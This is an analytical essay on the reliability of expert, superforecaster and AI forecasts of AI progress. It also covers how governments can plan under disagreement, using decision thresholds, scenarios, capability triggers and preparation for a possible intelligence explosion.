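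Portfolio lists ESPAI's dates as moving the other way, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. These three revisions are only weak evidence that the forecasts fail the test, although all were towards an earlier date and the natural drift would have been towards a later one. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be earlier one time in eight, and the first was only two years. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later in 2022 before it moved earlier, and each round surveyed a new sample.

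The latest revision is also smaller than the five-year shift in the 50% date suggests. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2047, which implies about 41% by 2042 if the curve was roughly straight between those points. Fourteen months later, respondents gave 50% by 2042. A rise of nine percentage points is a reasonable response to a year of fast progress. The 50% date moved much more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, falling by 12 years, but a single shock such as ChatGPT can cause one big revision even in a well-calibrated group. The ESPAI dates are therefore only weak evidence that researchers reacted too slowly.

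LEAP offers a cleaner test because the same people answered twice. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, on average by less than half a level on the ten-level scale. But of the 264 people who answered both times, 15% (about 40) raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% (about 29) lowered theirs by more than one, a difference that could easily be chance.

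Many small changes still added up to a shift in the most common answer. The share of experts who thought an impact like electricity's was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common answer moved up to this level from the one below. A single upward revision is not enough to show that panellists are reacting too slowly, since news moves forecasts up or down. If the averages rise again each time the institute repeats the question, that will be much better evidence.

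Well-known individual forecasters have moved their predicted dates for AGI both earlier and later. Most of those who published at least two forecasts moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Many then moved them later in 2025, including Amodei and the *AI 2027* team, though Todd moved his earlier. All who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their own forecasts had moved slightly earlier since their previous update.

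The test allows such reversals, but they could also mean that these forecasters overreact to the latest models. Their revisions would then be predictable in a different way, with each large move followed by a move back. There are too few revisions to tell, and some of the forecasters changed their definition of AGI between forecasts. The forecasters also read the same news and one another's forecasts, so ten of them revising in the same direction may be little more evidence than one revision.

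### Has human-level AI always been twenty years away?

For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. This is the usual evidence for the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If each generation predicts the same wait, the predicted date keeps moving later.

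That pattern does not prove that the predictors knew nothing. As the HLMI example shows, someone who thinks a discovery is equally likely in any year will always predict the same wait and can still be well calibrated. Armstrong and Sotala mostly collected single dates, so their data cannot show how confident people were. A person who said "twenty years" in 1970 and meant a 50% chance was not clearly wrong when 1990 passed.

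The surveys do not fit the joke well either. The median wait was 50 years in the 1972 poll and about 28 years in the answers that Müller and Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013. The median wait in ESPAI then fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Some of these differences come from changes in the definition and the sample, but ESPAI kept the same definition and its predicted date still moved earlier.

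In a Breezy Scroll report, Émile Torres, a critic of such surveys, cites 2012 research in which experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. If this refers to Armstrong and Sotala, it should carry little weight. In 2016 Katja Grace traced their comparison of experts with non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed that it was a mistake. Nobody in 2012 could have identified the accurate predictions of human-level AI anyway, because the only ones that could be checked were those whose dates had passed, and all of those were too early. Checking forecasts today has the opposite bias, since the milestones that have arrived tend to reveal forecasts that were too slow.

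### Trend lines and AI forecasters as rivals to experts

If a simple trend does as well as people, a planner could use it instead, but someone still has to choose which trend. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also made a mistake about scale. Under steady proportional growth, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a gain of only two points after 10% will forecast far too little progress.

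Lifland and colleagues show how much a trend model can depend on judgement. They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They used to rely mainly on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work when they use AI. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

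Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three researchers, estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today were only 1.2, uplift minus one would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months. Each of these inputs is partly an expert's opinion, so the model is mostly a way of organising expert judgement. It also makes that judgement easier to check, since the researchers can measure uplift again in a year.

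AI systems have recently begun to rival human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest covering a wide range of world events, for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that AI agents had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated test.

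AI forecasting systems work faster than human experts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the companies that build these systems, says they can do a week's research in half an hour. Developers can also test a system on past events, which they can't do with human experts because the experts remember what happened. They give the system only the information available before the event, let it make a forecast, and repeat this with different instructions until they find what works.

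These results mostly come from short-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have been settled and that these lean towards the shortest periods. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but the point is correct. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are common in policy, when the institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article.

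AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Astral Codex Ten suggests that both start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, a method that works well elsewhere. In AI, a broad theory such as "more computing power keeps making models better" has done better than this cautious method. Some experts reply that AI abilities all rise together, so the misses since 2022 may amount to one large error that forecasters will not necessarily repeat. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly does not help much, because the system raises all its estimates without working out what faster progress would lead to.

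AI was also hard to forecast before the latest surge. In an older analysis of its own record, Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Metaculus rejected the description of this as "near chance", and the score also depends on how hard the questions were. Still, the result suggests that replacing one kind of forecaster with another will not remove most of the uncertainty.

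### Why short-range scores leave long-range disputes open

The best short-range forecasters in the XPT did not agree about the distant future, so planners cannot look to them for a shared view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the danger from AI.

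AI Digest's participants showed a similar pattern over a shorter range. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the 2025 benchmarks than those who expected it by 2030, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean, so a high score on FrontierMath would not show whose AGI forecast is right. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, partly because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives them more weight and expects AGI much sooner.

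On the four AI questions in the XPT, the experts gave the actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Together, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by only about 3 to 1 if a single cause lay behind all four. Either way, they are evidence about progress up to 2025. The chance of extinction by 2100 also depends on how people use much more powerful systems and how well they control them, which maths tests don't measure.

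Some of the XPT's next questions close in 2030 and are closer to the real dispute. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

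## What disagreement means for planning

Expert forecasts of AI can help governments plan even when the experts disagree. A planner often needs to know only whether a probability is above some level, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can agree about that. Some critics conclude that governments should leave these forecasts out of their plans, because the forecasts conflict and no track record shows which experts to trust. Experts do conflict, and their accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of who is right about AGI or extinction. But the critics also assume that a plan needs an agreed forecast, and often it doesn't.

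### The case against using risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic to accept a probability only with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.

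Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can infer how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. Forecasters have no such data or theory for extinction from AI. They have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

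That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic forecasting record could show whose small probabilities are right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

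The number is so large partly because the two imagined forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so about events with a true chance below 1% would matter. A tournament made up only of such questions could therefore detect the bias with about a thousand. It would measure skill at forecasting unlikely events in general, not extinction from AI in particular, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, but the bias is much easier to detect than they suggest.

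They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes those who disagree an explanation based on more than a guess. For example, a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have definite drawbacks, while the harm it is meant to prevent is speculative. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers, which would rule out ESPAI's extinction figures.

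Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of catastrophe, not to expert prediction in general. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. But they warn that the milestone has to be meaningful. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

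Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of relying on a probability. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists "no regret" measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures on the list, such as promoting competition through open models, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, cautiously. That advice depends on a forecast, because it makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon.

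### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that refusing to give a probability still implies one. If a government knows that preparing is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 5%, but does not prepare, it is acting as if the chance were lower. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions probably would.

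Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only those people must justify their probabilities. This is a reasonable argument against a ban on open models but a much weaker one against spending on vaccines or safety testing. Inaction also implies only a range of probabilities, in this case anything below 5%, and a government may have other reasons not to act, such as a tight budget.

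A product manager at Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can check who has been right about AI progress. If a minister calls a risk "real but remote", no outcome can prove the statement wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be checked, so the remaining dispute is about forecasts that nobody can score.

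Another reply is that wide disagreement is evidence against confident plans. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say will not. The lack of consensus would not persuade anyone to board. The comparison is persuasive partly because missing a flight is a small loss. Halting AI development would be a much larger one, so the same split among experts might not justify it. AI experts also have no examples of AGI to study, unlike aircraft engineers, who have seen many aeroplanes.

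The comparison is still a reason to avoid any plan that makes sense only if one group of experts is right. A government would need more confidence than expert opinion supports to close its AI safety office because it expects AGI to be decades away, or to stop training doctors because it expects AI to replace them by 2030.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people act together than for what each person does. He recommends hedging against early arrival while preparing for a much later one. A research community can do both, with some people working on safeguards needed next year and others on projects that take a decade. Ord's median estimate is 2038, according to Wiblin, but he does not rule out arrival within nine months.

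### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose advanced AI would cause a loss of 100 if it arrived by a certain date and nobody had prepared. Preparation costs 10 and cuts the loss to 30, so it saves 70 if the AI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of arrival by that date, preparing is worthwhile when 70*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 10/70 (about 14%).

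Three experts put the probability at 5%, 20% and 60%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including the cost of preparing.

| Expert's probability | No preparation | Preparation costing 10 | Preparation costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 60% | 60 | 28 | 20 |

When preparation costs 10, the 5% expert would advise against it and the others would recommend it. If it costs 2, the threshold falls to 2/70, or about 3%, and all three would recommend it. The experts disagree just as much in both cases, but their disagreement affects their advice only when the threshold lies between their forecasts.

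The example also shows the value of better forecasting. Suppose the planner considers each expert equally likely to be right. Preparing at a cost of 10 then has an average expected cost of 18.5. If the planner could find out which expert was right, and skip the preparation if it was the 5% expert, the average would fall to 16.3, so settling the dispute is worth about 2.2. When preparation costs 2, the planner will prepare whichever expert is right, so settling the dispute is worth nothing.

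Sometimes the decision to prepare depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. If preparation cost 15, the threshold would be about 21%, which is above the experts' median of 20% but below their mean of 28%.

Real planners do not know the costs and losses precisely either. If preparation cut the loss only from 100 to 80, it would save 20, and at a cost of 10 the threshold would rise to 50%. Two people with the same timeline could then disagree about whether to prepare because they disagree about whether preparation works. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more serious problem in *AI as Normal Technology*: a policy might make things worse. If it did, no probability would justify it, and a more accurate timeline would not help the planner discover this.

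### Choosing without probabilities

A planner who distrusts all three experts might prefer a rule that needs no probabilities, such as *minimax regret*. Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice in hindsight, and the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If preparation costs 10 and advanced AI does not arrive, preparing has a regret of 10. If advanced AI does arrive, a prepared planner pays 10 + 30 = 40 and an unprepared one pays 100, so failing to prepare has a regret of 60. Under this rule, the planner prepares, because 10 is less than 60.

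This rule leaves out how likely the AI is to arrive, so the advice would be the same if the chance were one in a million. In this example, the advice is to prepare whenever that costs less than 35, which is exactly what a planner who thought the chance was 50% would do. The rule therefore replaces the probability with an arbitrary one.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret can also give results that depend on options nobody chooses. If preparation costs 40, the largest regret is 40 for preparing and 30 for not preparing, so the rule favors not preparing. If a stronger measure that costs 50 and prevents the whole loss becomes available, the best possible outcome if AI arrives is a cost of 50, and the largest regret for doing nothing rises from 30 to 50. The largest regret for the original preparation is still 40, so the rule now favors it, although its cost and benefit haven't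 changed.

The common mistakes listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* include choosing a plan to minimise regret and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In this example, minimax regret does guard against carrying on as usual, but only because the loss from being unprepared is large.

Some people argue that the stakes are too high for the exact probability to matter much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their capacity to regulate later. It argues that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. In the example, multiplying the loss by 1,000 would lower the threshold from 14% to 0.014%, and all three experts would agree to prepare.

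This argument works best for measures whose only real cost is money, and Winter and Bullock restrict it to measures that barely affect innovation. But it doesn't help much in choosing between measures, since it would support nearly all of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that the same reasoning could justify almost any amount of precaution. The harm from too much precaution is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that a regulation prevented.

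### Scenarios and options that suit several of them

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios instead of arguing over exact dates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could likewise plan for AGI in 2029, AGI in 2050 and an AI industry that stalls. Sarma and colleagues would prioritize scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. A scenario can therefore deserve attention even if most experts expect something else.

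Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. Planners must judge which scenarios are plausible, and a government with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on each. Planners may also prefer comfortable futures to disruptive ones. Some scenarios also leave too little time to prepare. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready.

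Planners can use a set of scenarios to look for measures that do acceptably in all of them. Sarma and colleagues suggest technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems, monitoring of trends and forums for international coordination. People with opposed forecasts can sometimes agree on such measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that the two camps substantially agree on policy priorities, though they disagree fundamentally about the long run. They also share some near-term expectations, including that AI will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

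The weakness of this approach is that measures acceptable in every scenario tend to be modest. Testing AI systems, for example, is useful in every scenario but may not be enough in the worst one. The approach also doesn't settle disputes over measures that would help a lot in one scenario and do harm in another, such as restricting open models.

Agreement also does not guarantee action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little to build resilience. Both camps support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety research, but they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. They suggest this is because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate for years, while the president can restrict a few companies with a single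 order. Resilience may therefore be the hardest policy to carry out, even if it is the best in theory.

### Commitments triggered by measured capabilities

Planners can also postpone expensive measures until AI reaches some measured level of ability. Suppose a standby plan costs 2, which pays for monitoring and legal powers. If a warning comes, the government spends another 10 on the preparation from the earlier example. Assume a warning comes in time in 80% of cases where advanced AI arrives, and a false alarm occurs in 10% of cases where it does not. The last column shows the results if the 80% falls to 40%.

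| Expert's probability | No preparation | Prepare now for 10 | Standby plan, 80% of warnings in time | Standby plan, 40% of warnings in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 13.2 | 18 |
| 60% | 60 | 28 | 33.6 | 48 |

If warnings are reliable, the standby plan is the 20% expert's first choice, and it costs the other two experts at most 5.6 more than their own first choices. Experts who could never agree to prepare now might well accept the standby plan. If warnings are unreliable, the plan is nobody's first choice, and the 60% expert would consider it a serious mistake.

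The value of a trigger depends on how long the response takes. Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. Sarma and colleagues would tie each response to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should depend on what models have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to build the retraining and benefit systems beforehand.

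A trigger also needs a measure that people will not dispute when the time comes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should abandon the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether AI has passed that halfway mark depends on what is counted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, but in August it completed only 26% of research and development work there with just high-level human supervision.

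Sarma and colleagues are wary of indicators that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer indicators that prompt a review, since nobody can foresee what the right response will be. However, a review lets everyone resume the original argument, which committing in advance was supposed to prevent. One compromise would be to make minor, reversible steps automatic, such as more frequent testing, and to require a review before major ones.

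Companies hold much of the necessary data and may not want to report numbers that could lead to regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest common reporting standards, agreed across the industry or with the government's help.

### Forecasts of what a policy would do

A minister who knows that some disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. The METR pilot used conditional questions to find the source of a disagreement, but planners can also use them to compare actions.

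Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate how six policies would affect economic growth and the share of people in the labour force. The policy with the largest expected effect on growth was a federal programme to speed up AI research and infrastructure, which 55.8% of economists supported. A job guarantee had the largest expected effect on the labour force, but only 13.7% of economists supported it, compared with 71.8% for retraining displaced workers. People who agree on a policy's likely effects may still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they also care about its cost and fairness.

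Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance of a serious AI accident if the government starts licensing AI models and 10% if it does not. They may expect a government to introduce licences only when AI already looks dangerous, without thinking that licences cause accidents. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scenarios, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

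For the six policies, the researchers avoided this problem by asking directly for each policy's effect in isolation. But nobody can score the answers properly, because the country will either adopt a policy or not, and the other outcome can't be observed.

Published forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to plan around it, which helped keep it true. A forecast of early AGI could prompt investment that brings AGI closer, or regulation that delays it. If a warning leads a government to prevent a disaster, it may later look like a false alarm.

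### Planning for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, apply several of these ideas to a possibility that experts dispute. They define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They do not estimate its overall probability, but they argue that the evidence makes it a serious possibility and that the stakes are high enough to justify preparing for it.

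The dispute is partly about whether better AI would produce enough extra research to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Economists express this balance as a number, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1, so the data are consistent with progress either speeding up or fading.

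They also calculate how fast an explosion could be, averaging the estimates for the three areas to find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI already does all the research and that nothing else slows it down. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that mixed.

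On the same assumptions, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast after one year and ten times as fast five months later. A government whose triggers relied on annual reports might see a manageable acceleration in the first report and have no time left to act by the second. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider annual assessments too slow if AI could transform society in the late 2020s.

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve estimates of *r*. Companies should also report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is advancing. They want governments to develop emergency plans, ways to slow or pause automated research, and methods for checking that other countries keep to an agreement.

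These proposals require very different levels of confidence that an intelligence explosion is coming. Reporting takes little effort, so even someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely could support it, especially as the data would help to settle the question. The power to pause research could delay valuable discoveries, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse it by slowing every company except a favoured one. Using that power would require a much higher probability of an explosion, but they do not say how high. They also acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define, so people who disagree about whether one is coming could also disagree about whether it has begun.

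### A survey of foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed people who work on international affairs, whereas most surveys of AI's future question people who build or study AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR asked who would be able to build the most capable systems in 2035 and whether countries would govern them under common rules, but not when advanced AI would arrive.

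Respondents split on how many actors would be able to build AI. On a 100-point scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46% answered on the concentrated side and 54% on the other. Only 10% answered between 40 and 60, so the average describes a future that few of them expected. CFR suggests that one group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the other expects cheaper methods. Expectations also differed by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

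The foreign policy experts agreed much more about governance than about the technology. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Experts who disagree about whether a few actors or dozens can build advanced AI could therefore still agree to strengthen those institutions, since they expect them to fall short in either case.

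The respondents may agree partly because of who they are. CFR recruited them from its own members and a network of partner institutes. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America, and of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. These are reasons to be cautious about their views on who will build AI, but less so about their views on institutions, which most of them know well.

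CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, describes the survey as part of a scenario project. The questions about concentration and governance form the axes of a chart with four possible worlds. Because few respondents expected coherent governance, most answers fall into two of the four. Planners who followed majority opinion would ignore the other two, although one of the main uses of scenarios is to prepare for futures that most people do not expect.

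The survey also included conditional questions, and CFR's summary misreports one of them. It states that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent if it happened, and they thought the same of a binding international treaty. They were not estimating how likely either event was, but a planner who relied on the summary might conclude that experts expect reform to begin with a disaster.
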